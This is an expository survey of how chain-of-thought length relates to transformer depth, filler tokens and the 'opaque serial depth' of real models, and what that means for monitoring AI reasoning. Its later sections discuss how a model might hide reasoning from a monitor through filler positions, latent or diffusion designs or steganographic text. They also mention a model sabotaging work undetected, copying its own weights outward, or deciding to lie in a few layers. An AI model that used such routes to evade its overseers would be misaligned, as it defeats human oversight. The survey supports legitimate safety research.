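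In experiments, small models can skip written steps only to a limited extent. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity with up to 500 bits, and the models still succeeded when they wrote only about every third running result. With medians, leaving out even every second step sometimes caused failures. On permutations of five objects, He and colleagues trained models to write T steps for n permutations, and only those with T = n solved the task. Fewer steps should be enough in principle, since a network that can combine three permutations in one pass needs to write only every third result.

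In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) get similar bounds from a different assumption. They assume that wherever the text is split in two, each new token can depend on the earlier part only through a fixed number of bits summarizing it and a fixed number of its individual tokens, selected based on the later part. They prove that a model with this limit needs a chain proportional to the string's length, n, to decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s (majority), and one proportional to the number of links to decide whether a route exists in a graph. But a long input doesn't always require a long chain. If the task is to follow references from one item to the next, the number of written steps depends on how many references the model must follow.

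The assumptions matter so much that they change which problems count as hard. Parity needs no written steps in Tomlinson and colleagues' model, because the parity of the earlier part is a single bit. Majority needs none for a softmax transformer with about log n bits of precision, since one head can average all the inputs. Under Amiri and colleagues' assumptions, both need long chains. (Their argument also covers majority, because fixing a tenth of the bits can't settle which side wins.)

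| Problem | Softmax attention, about log n bits | Each head reads one position | Fixed information across any line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | No chain | Proportional to n | No chain |
| Majority | No chain | Proportional to n | Proportional to n |
| Route in a graph | More than log n, if TC0 doesn't contain all of L | Proportional to the length of the list of links | Proportional to the number of links |

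Deployed models write chains that fit the linear bounds. GPT-5.2's chains grew roughly in proportion to the input on the problems that Tomlinson and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote even more, and accuracy fell considerably when the researchers limited reasoning tokens. The models may write long chains partly out of habit. The loss of accuracy is better evidence that they needed the tokens, although a model trained with a small token budget might have done better.

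Running time gives a more general bound on chain length. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that if the fastest possible algorithm for a problem takes t(n) steps and a forward pass takes about n², the chain must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens. Otherwise, running the transformer would be a faster algorithm. So NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, have no polynomial-length chains unless P = NP. The bound helps little with easier problems, because computer scientists have rarely proved that a specific problem needs more than n² time.

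A shallow computation can't produce the chain all at once either. He and colleagues also prove that the total variation distance between a model's chains and a shallow imitation of them is at least the accuracy the model gains over a shallow circuit. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no chains in common. If TC0 and NC1 differ, shallow circuits can only guess on long lists of even permutations, so the distance must be almost 59/60 or more for a model that is always right with a chain. Once the chain is complete, however, a single pass can read the answer from it.

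### One long chain or many short ones

Instead of writing one long chain, a model can write many short ones and take a majority vote. Voting fails on graph connectivity when the chains have constant length. Mirtaheri and colleagues also compare chains whose length grows with the graph. For this second comparison, they replace the transformer with a simpler explorer that can only look up which points are linked to a given point. They assume that a chain of thought can do no better than an explorer whose number of lookups is proportional to the chain's length.

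In the simplest example, the graph is two separate paths of L links each, and the task is to decide which of two endpoints lies on the same path as the starting point. An explorer can always find the answer with L − 1 questions. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, so taking a vote among such explorers doesn't improve accuracy.

Their exponential result uses "bridge" graphs. These contain about d forks in a row, and at each fork one branch reaches the next fork in l links while the other takes 2l. From the fork, the explorer can't tell which is which. For any δ between 0 and 1, (1 + δ)·2·l·d questions are enough to succeed with probability at least

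1 − e^(−d·δ²/2)

With only (1 − δ)·1.5·l·d questions, the probability of success is at most

1/2 + e^(−3·d·δ²/4)

With d = 400 and δ = 0.2, an explorer that can ask 2.4·l·d questions succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time. With half as many questions, its chance of success is at most about six in a million above one half, even though the shortest route would take fewer questions than that. If the short attempts fail independently, a majority vote would have to combine about a billion of them to be right two times in three. The number of attempts required grows exponentially with the number of forks.

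This theorem is about explorers, and Mirtaheri and colleagues give only heuristic reasons for applying it to transformers, but their experimental results are consistent with doing so. They tested an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and small transformers that they had trained on bridge graphs. Over some range of lengths, both needed many more chains to make up for making each one slightly shorter. When they trained models with reinforcement learning on connectivity problems, the chains gradually got longer.

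The shortest written solution may also be hard to produce. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained some models to write only the shortest route and others to write out a search, including wrong turns. To write the shortest route, a model must pick the right branch at each fork before exploring either. Models trained to write very short chains did barely better than guessing, even though a correct short chain would have proved the answer.

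### What training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal choose every weight by hand, and point out that their constructions don't imply transformers can learn to use written steps effectively. Theorists have started to study learning too, for example in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

Some softmax transformers can compute parity in a single pass, but in practice models have trouble learning it on long strings unless their training includes written steps. Amiri and colleagues draw on an explanation by Hahn and Rofin (2024) based on sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. Parity is sensitive to every bit. Small changes to weights that compute such a function on long inputs ruin the result, and training rarely settles on such weights. When the model writes running parities, each new token depends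 only on the previous one and the next bit. The chain helps here by making parity easier to learn, since the network already had enough depth to compute it.

Multiplication follows the same pattern. Amiri and colleagues trained a transformer to multiply 12-digit numbers without a chain of thought. It predicted the digits at both ends of the product accurately but did much worse on the middle digits, which are the most sensitive to changes in the input. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether any realistic transformer could learn much shorter chains for these problems.

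Most of these theorems also describe the worst case as inputs grow longer. Amiri and colleagues' bound guarantees that some strings of each length need a long chain, but most strings might need less. The proofs don't give precise constants, so "proportional to n" could mean one token per item or one per hundred items. Proving that long strings need long chains also doesn't settle whether a model has to write anything for a string of twenty bits.

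## Extra tokens that carry no information

When a model writes "ball under 5" after a swap, the text feeds that result back into the first layer. The new tokens also add columns to the grid, and each column does some computation that later columns can use. Researchers separate these two benefits by replacing the chain of thought with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. Filler tokens are the same for every question, so they carry no information about the problem. Theorists also call them padding or pause tokens.

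### Width without depth

Filler keeps the extra columns but removes the route back to the first layer. A dot enters its column as a dot, whatever the network has computed at the dots before it. Later dots can read what it computed only at higher layers, so in a 28-layer model a path through a thousand dots still passes through at most 28 layers. This holds even if the model writes the dots itself, as long as it always writes the same row. (If it could choose how many to write, the number would carry a little information.)

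Extra width can still help. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a version in which each item is a short string of digits, and each place is added separately, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Suppose the list is A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. The answer is yes, because the digits of B, C and D add up to 10 in both places, which leaves 00.

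An attention layer compares positions two at a time, but a list of n items contains about n³/6 triples. With one dot for each pair, a layer can compute all the pair sums at once, so the dot for C and D gets 90. In the next layer, each dot attends to any item that cancels its sum, which is B for the C and D dot. The answer position then checks whether any dot has a match. A longer list requires more dots, but the number of layers stays the same.

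### What padding can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens can solve all the problems in TC0 and no others. The upper limit was already known, since adding n² dots to a prompt only makes it longer, and a circuit whose size is polynomial in n² also has size polynomial in n.

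To show that transformers with padding can solve every problem in TC0, Merrill and Sabharwal use the fact that a logical formula can describe each of these problems. The formulas contain phrases such as "there is a position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". For a formula with k variables and an input of n items, the transformer gets n^k padding tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. With three variables and a list of 100 items, that is a million tokens.

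Each layer evaluates one level of the formula for all assignments at once. To check whether some position i makes a statement true, each token attends equally to the n tokens that agree with it on every other variable. If the statement is true at c of them, the attention head returns c/n, and the network checks whether this is more than 1/(2n). For "most pairs", the head averages over n² tokens, and the network checks whether c/n² is more than 1/2. The number of layers depends on the formula's nesting depth, which doesn't change with input length.

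The proof assumes saturated attention and about log n bits of precision. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary softmax attention gives the same result, although its proof lets the weights depend on the input length. Wider vectors add no power if each position has at least about log n bits in total. But with constant precision, padded transformers can solve only the problems in AC0.

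*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that pause tokens can't always make up for missing layers. At constant precision, for any number of layers, there are problems that a deeper transformer can solve but the shallower one can't, even with polynomially many pause tokens. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. The paper also reports that two-layer transformers could learn parity with pause tokens but apparently not without them.

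Looping, which repeats a block of layers, adds the depth that padding lacks. Merrill and Sabharwal show that padded transformers can solve every problem in NC if the number of repeats can grow as any fixed power of log n. Chain of thought is still more powerful unless NC equals P.

### Learning to use the dots

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but early experiments suggested that training rarely produced them. Pfau and colleagues trained a small Llama model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on ten million 3SUM problems. On lists of 12 items, the model was right every time with filler tokens and 66 per cent of the time without them, which was close to guessing. On lists of six, it could learn the task either way.

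The model learned to use filler dots only when half its training examples spelled out the sum of every pair, which separate dots can compute in parallel. When it trained on filler alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent on lists of 14 items. In another test, later steps in the written examples depended on earlier results, and eight of nine training runs showed no benefit from filler. Most human explanations also proceed step by step, so ordinary text might not teach a model to use filler either.

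Sachan's *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* (2023) reported that commercial models of the time got little benefit from filler, and Pfau and colleagues note that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with it than when they answered immediately. By the end of 2025, however, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy without a chain of thought from 45 to 51 per cent on fairly easy competition mathematics. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

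### Thirteen models and seventeen fillers

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, covering 13 models and 17 fillers, including counting, Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, animal names and dots. The models did three synthetic tasks of 1,000 problems each: multiplying four-digit numbers, working out nested expressions with five to seven operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. Wherever the software allowed it, the researchers inserted the filler and the word "Answer:" themselves, so the model could not write out any working.

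The reported gains reach 13 percentage points. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models without filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Prompts in both conditions included ten solved examples.

| Model | Nested arithmetic (%) | Multiplication (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
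| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 appears to gain far more, going from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent on arithmetic, but this result is unreliable. The model wrote out reasoning in about 90 per cent of its responses, and its software doesn't let researchers prevent this by starting the answer for it. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses, which probably left mostly easy problems. Discarding responses also raised the score of Opus 4.5, which was 67.4 per cent with this method but 57.0 per cent when they prevented the model from reasoning.

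The effect of filler also varied with its type, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. None of the 17 types helped Qwen3-235B with nested arithmetic, but all of them helped it count variables. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 types lowered its multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no examples, but all 17 raised it when there were ten, by about two points on average. Random numbers and digits of pi were among the worst fillers without examples and among the best with them.

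The content of filler should matter much less if filler only provided extra columns. Some fillers also change how a model behaves. When Baherwani and colleagues ran a newer model, Qwen3.5-397B, on their own machines, using animal names as filler cut its multiplication accuracy from 90.6 per cent to zero. The model had switched from short answers to long outputs.

Filler can also help with a second task. The researchers told Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. It did so for 33.5 per cent of odd products without filler and 44.5 per cent with it, and it multiplied in the other cases just as accurately with filler as without. Filler did not significantly improve performance on two harder rules. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for certain fillers, but no lasting benefit from them at test time.

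### Does the filler work on the question?

Baherwani and colleagues found that animal names used as filler helped Qwen3-235B a lot on the variable-counting task, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. To see what happens inside the network, they used activation patching. They ran the model with Fibonacci filler but replaced the activations at the filler positions, in one layer at a time, with those from a run with animal names.

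Replacing the activations at any tested layer up to layer 30 closed more than 90 per cent of the accuracy gap. The effect shrank to 40 per cent at layer 60, and from layer 70 onwards the replacement slightly reduced accuracy. The result is expected for the lowest layers, where swapping activations is almost the same as swapping the filler words. The decline at higher layers suggests that most of the useful information in the filler has already moved to later positions by then.

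Linear probes gave similar results. The researchers averaged the activations over the filler and trained a probe to predict the correct answer, which random guessing would get right 20 per cent of the time. At layer 75, the probe's accuracy was 70.0 per cent with animal names, 54.7 per cent with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0 per cent without filler. The activations at the animal names therefore contain information about the answer, though the model may not use it.

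One result is evidence against the idea that the model works on the problem at the filler positions. On multiplication without solved examples, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. The researchers then blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, including the question, so the model could not work on the question at those positions. Accuracy was still 60.7 per cent. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may instead change how the model distributes its attention, or help by moving the answer to a later position.

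Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points on multiplication when filler came after the question but only 1.6 when it came before. This comparison doesn't settle whether filler tokens have to attend to the question to help, because filler after the question also puts more distance between the question and the answer.

### Reading values from the dots

On other tasks and models, there is better evidence that filler positions do hold work on the question. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models. One of their tasks was to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Another used a short system of equations, for example:

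bec = 50, cad = 2·bec − 21, what is 2·cad − 29?

The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these equations from 31 to 61 per cent, but its accuracy on adding two facts rose only from 21 to 24 per cent.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the network's final readout to a vector from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model was wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts without adding them.

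The model also uses what these positions contain. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the KV cache at the filler positions from the first question to the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens for the second question. In 13 per cent of cases, the model gave that answer. Copying the cache doesn't change any token's position, so a shift in position can't explain the effect.

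They also tested whether an auditor could recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens across the filler, subtracted the average over many questions, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, which guessed the values. Across the four tasks, the better of two such judges had the right values among its top two guesses 82 to 94 per cent of the time. These figures cover only questions that the model under test had answered correctly, and the judge sometimes relied on related words. On the two-fact task with DeepSeek V3, the judge's success fell from 82 to 36 per cent when they gave it only the numbers. The method might also miss a goal or an intention, which doesn't correspond to a single token.

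The equations show where intermediate values appear with filler and with written working. Without either, the values appear at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values follow the same order of layers but are spread across the dots. With a written chain, each value appears just before the model writes it. Brauer and colleagues base this comparison on a visual summary of one task, but it matches what the theory predicts. The dots spread a single pass over more token positions, and the last step still has to happen in the upper layers.

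### What a filler comparison can establish

If a model fails when it answers immediately but succeeds with filler, it had enough layers for the problem, because filler doesn't add any. DeepSeek V3's extra correct answers on the equations are an example, and they didn't require the model to write anything meaningful. Comparing thinking mode with instant mode can't show this, because a written chain both adds columns and passes results back. A filler condition of similar length helps separate these two effects, and a study of moral decisions has used one as a control.

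When filler tokens don't help, the result is harder to interpret. The problem may need more serial steps than the network has layers, or the model may never have learned to use filler for that task, as with Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Even in the newer models, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler helped much less than a written chain of thought on the same problems.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track five cups through a long enough game without writing down intermediate results. Filler dots don't remove this limit, because the transformer stays within TC0 with any polynomial number of them.

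## How much serial work fits between written tokens in real models

The theorems about depth describe prompts that grow without limit. A deployed model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum prompt length, so researchers can estimate how many dependent operations it can perform before it has to write a token. They want this number because it affects whether people can catch dangerous AI behaviour by reading what a model writes.

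### From bounded depth to visible reasoning

Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently hard tasks, some of a model's reasoning has to be visible. Their argument has four premises:

1. A transformer can perform only a limited chain of dependent steps between one written token and the next.
2. Some tasks require a longer chain, probably including many of the most dangerous ones.
3. Writing tokens is the only way to extend the chain.
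4. People can understand the tokens.

If all four are true, people can read at least part of the reasoning on any task that exceeds the limit. A monitor, usually another AI model, could then check the text for signs of sabotage or deception.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on the limit. They don't simply count layers, because designs differ in what a layer contains. Instead, they ask how deep a circuit has to be to compute the same function as the network. The circuit works on real numbers rather than bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a function f is

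Depth(f) = min_C max_P length(P)

where C is any circuit that computes f, and P is any path through C from an input to an output. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of parameters in the network. Without this condition, an enormous lookup table could replace almost any computation.

A model that writes many tokens runs the network many times, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all the passes into one large circuit. They mark the points that people can interpret, such as the prompt and the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between marked points. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass on the longest text it can process.

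Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so their algorithm calculates an upper bound on depth from the operations in the network's design. It starts at an interpretable point and works backwards until it reaches another interpretable point. At each operation, it adds the operation's depth to that of its deepest input. An operation on one or two numbers has depth 1. Adding n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pair totals in pairs, and so on.

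Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and then sets negative results to zero. This costs 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights, adds them up, and sets negative results to zero. This costs 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them up, which costs 1 + 2 = 3.

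The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, but the true depth is 1. Once the weights are fixed, the network is a function from one number to another whose graph consists of straight segments, and the definition allows any such function as a single gate.

### What the numbers for Gemma count

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the text.

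| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 |

The length of the text has little effect on the bound. Doubling the length adds only 8 for the smallest model, because 22 of its 26 layers attend to no more than 512 tokens and only the other four get deeper as the text gets longer.

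These figures count elementary operations such as additions, not steps of reasoning. Each of the 22 short-range layers contributes 169 to the total: 71 from attention, 28 from the feed-forward part, 2 from adding results to the residual stream, and 68 from four normalizations, which only rescale a vector to a standard size. If the model tracked a ball under shuffled cups at one swap per layer, it could follow 26 swaps, not 4,490. Combining swaps in pairs might get it to a few hundred, if the model learned that method in training.

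The total also depends on what counts as an elementary operation. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, get a bound of only 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. They allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a single gate can multiply two activations by their weights, add the results, and set a negative total to zero. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d entries, and a maximum length of S tokens, their measure is roughly

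L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

They recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, calculating both the same way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates bounds from a model's code in a few seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 are 27 to 29 per cent higher than the hand calculations. The program gave a depth of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, a design that sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. The mixture-of-experts model had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that such designs probably reduce depth, but their example also had only 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48. They also ran it on 512 tokens instead of Gemma's maximum of 128,000, although by the hand formula for Gemma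 this difference changes the depth by only 128.

A later calculation with the same program gave the opposite result, with greater depth for the mixture-of-experts model. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B. They explain that the program counts a sorting step in mixture-of-experts code toward depth. This step, which adds nothing to the model's reasoning, groups the tokens by expert to save time, and the code later restores the original order.

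Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge a similar flaw in their own definition of depth. Each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers twice runs a series of normalizations on a small table of numbers. These operations add about 12,200 to the model's measured depth, although each one takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters.

The bounds are therefore most useful for spotting large differences between designs. They can't prove that a model has to write anything on a particular task. That would require showing that every circuit of reasonable size for the task is deeper than the bound, and theorists can't yet rule out very shallow circuits even for P-complete problems.

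Ordinary scaling probably won't soon remove the limit on serial work between written tokens. By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, no open model with a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If companies continue to increase training compute fivefold each year, depth should grow by about 22 per cent a year and double every three to four years, whereas running the same layers twice would double it immediately.

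Models can also get better at using the depth they have. Sheffield and colleagues note that training a model to do several written steps in one pass doesn't increase its depth. This makes an informal test by MBaert hard to interpret. The test used random programs that repeatedly update four variables, and models had to give a final value without reasoning tokens. GPT-6 Astra could handle programs about four times as long as the next-best OpenAI model could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could, before its success rate fell to half. Yet according to OpenAI, Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result with statistical shortcuts instead of doing every step. On new versions of the test designed to prevent this, Astra still led by a factor of about three. Better training, a different design, or remaining shortcuts could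 all explain the gap.

### Do dangerous tasks need long chains?

Korbak and colleagues argue that the most severe harms usually require planning. A model would need to keep track of intermediate results to copy its own weights to an outside computer, or to sabotage a project without getting caught. Sheffield and colleagues add that a model could consider many strategies in parallel, but would probably have to develop and revise a specific one in sequence.

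Complexity theory gives this some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about planning in Markov decision processes, where each action has partly random effects. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only with log n can't solve this problem. Like the other hardness results, this one concerns the worst case, so a real plan for sabotage might be much easier.

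Some harmful actions need little planning. An agent with permission to delete a company's records could do so with one command. Korbak and colleagues accept that it's an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially as people give AI systems more control over high-stakes tasks. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models can do more in their activations.

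### Designs that bypass written tokens

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare ordinary transformers, where only written tokens can carry results back to the lower layers, with designs that pass information in other ways. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of entries in a vector, T is the number of tokens, and K is the number of latent reasoning steps. The depths leave out constant factors.

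| Design | What it passes on besides finished text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Keys and values, which only higher layers can use | L·(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers | A hidden state that each layer updates at every token | (L + T)·log D |
| Continuous latent thought | The final vector, which goes back to the first layer | K·L·(log T + log D) |
| Opaque persistent memory | Vectors that the model stores and reads in later sessions | No limit in terms of L, T and D |
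| Text diffusion | Drafts of the whole text | About one pass, if people can read the drafts |

Suppose a model has 50 layers and processes 10,000 tokens. In an ordinary transformer, the longest hidden path goes through 50 layers. With recurrent layers, it can take about 10,050 steps, because the path can move forward through the text as well as up through the layers. If the 10,000 tokens are steps of continuous latent thought, the path can pass through 500,000 layers.

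Some recurrent designs are much shallower than the table suggests. Mamba models update a hidden state one token at a time, but Sheffield and colleagues note that a circuit can compute the same results in parallel with only a logarithmic increase in depth. This is possible because neighbouring updates can be combined before the starting state is known, just as neighbouring swaps of the cups can. Kimi-K3, an open model that uses a related design called DeltaNet, is deeper than a standard transformer of its size but far shallower than a fully recurrent model.

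With opaque memory, each session can build on vectors that an earlier one stored, so the hidden chain can grow for as long as people use the system. Text memories don't cause this problem, because people can read them. Sheffield and colleagues apply the same rule to groups of agents, counting exchanged vectors but not text messages toward hidden depth.

Looped models multiply the depth of the repeated layers by the number of repeats. MBaert pointed out that if they also share cache slots between repeats, hidden depth can grow with every token. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through written tokens in ordinary transformers, but not necessarily in other designs.

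### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes the current tokens to the next, along with a vector for every position that blends the candidate tokens there, weighted by their probabilities.

If people can't interpret these vectors, the longest hidden path runs through all 48 revisions. Engels and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 608,016, which is 28.6 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model from which Google adapted DiffusionGemma. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would make its depth about a third as large. If people can interpret the vectors, the hidden path ends at each revision and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's.

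To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors. Keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3 per cent didn't lower scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then ran the model on 800 user prompts and compared the remaining tokens with the final text. Even in the earliest revisions, over 85 per cent of them matched or resembled a final token at the same or a nearby position. Most of the information in the vectors was therefore a prediction of the final text.

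This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, but some of the model's reasoning doesn't appear in the final text. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence while replacing any 3 in the units place with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it, so a monitor that read only the finished answer would miss the 3.

Monitors did about equally well on text from DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. But most of these answers were longer than one block, and DiffusionGemma writes its blocks in order, so much of the reasoning still passed through finished text. Engels and colleagues warn that hidden reasoning within a single block may be harder to detect. They also don't know whether the vectors would stay readable with larger blocks or much more reinforcement learning.

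### What counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the lack of a formal definition of "interpretable" as a key limitation of their method. They suggest testing whether people can use the text to answer questions about what the model did, such as whether a hint in the prompt influenced its answer. They also suggest looking at how the model was trained. Training a model to imitate human writing encourages it to use words with their ordinary meanings. Reinforcement learning adds a different incentive, which is to get the right answer.

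Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter rule for designs but a looser one for text. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them by imitating material that people can understand, and if developers haven't added new kinds of output or converted the tokens into a code for something else. With this rule, a company can calculate a model's depth before training it. But the tokens still count as readable even if reinforcement learning later turns the chain of thought into gibberish.

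The choice of rule can greatly change the result. Some models feed a blend of several possible tokens back into the network instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these blends interpretable, but Sheffield and colleagues don't, so their figures would differ by a factor of about a thousand over a thousand steps. Sheffield and colleagues also class DiffusionGemma as deep, despite Engels and colleagues' work, because its vectors don't come from imitating human material. Sheffield and colleagues expect methods for interpreting such vectors to work less well as models get larger.

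Some evidence suggests that ordinary chains of thought mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Emmons and colleagues (2025) in which models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor while still succeeding at tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. Another test is to paraphrase the reasoning, which should destroy any hidden code but keep the ordinary meaning. Sheffield and colleagues describe such an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a base model trained on paraphrased reasoning did about as well as one trained on the originals. But paraphrasing can hurt performance even if there is no hidden code, for example by removing words that express doubt.

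None of this guarantees that future chains of thought will be readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can, in theory, hide information undetectably in normal-looking text. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear.

Developers could watch for this by asking another language model to rate chains of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes rating their legibility and coverage (how much of the expected reasoning they contain). Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to publish policies on designs that could hide more reasoning, with opaque serial depth as a baseline measure.

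### What the text can leave out

A readable token shows only a snapshot of the computation. If a diffusion model writes "The answer is 8" in one draft and "The answer is 7" in the next, a reader can tell that the answer changed but not why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that ordinary chains of thought often explain the steps, because they imitate human reasoning, but the depth figure doesn't measure whether they do.

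Korbak and colleagues also claim only that some of the reasoning will appear in the text. The part a monitor needs to catch may be short enough to stay hidden. Suppose a model follows a ball through a million swaps and then lies about where it is. It may need to write down the ball's position along the way, but deciding to lie could take only a few layers and might happen before it writes anything. The chain of thought could then be accurate through the last swap and give no sign that the answer will be false.

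## Which tasks current models answer without written steps

Trained models usually fall well short of what their layers could do in principle. Researchers test what a model can do without written steps by comparing its score when it must answer immediately with its score when it can write first. Models that answer immediately lose a lot of accuracy on multi-step mathematics but very little on most multiple-choice questions about facts. They also often fail to combine two facts they know, even though this looks easy.

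### Making a model answer immediately

The simplest way to test a model without written steps is to ask for only the answer, but models don't always comply, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually didn't in Baherwani and colleagues' filler experiments. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) also tested direct prompts in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, but they let the model write up to 4,096 tokens, which left plenty of room for written steps. Writing steps in these tests makes a model look better at answering in one pass than it is.

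Capping the output length is stricter. Kurtulush allowed 32 tokens for most benchmarks, still enough for a short calculation such as "48/2 = 24, 48 + 24 = 72". A tight cap can also cut a model off before it reaches a correct answer. Kurtulush replies that models scored well on multiple-choice questions under the same cap, but a single letter takes fewer tokens than a sentence ending in a number.

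Researchers can also turn off a model's thinking mode, or start its answer for it as Baherwani and colleagues did. This may handicap a model that has had little practice at answering immediately. One remedy is to train the model to do so, as Cobbe and colleagues did in 2021 with a 6-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. According to Kurtulush, the model got 5.2 per cent right when trained to give only the answer and 20.6 per cent when trained to write the steps, a gap that lack of practice can't explain.

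Scores without CoT are hard to compare across studies. Kurtulush measured 23.1 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, whereas Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured 10 per cent for the same model. Garcia used only problems whose solutions take at least four steps, so the difference may come from the problems as much as from the method.

### Mathematics and multiple choice

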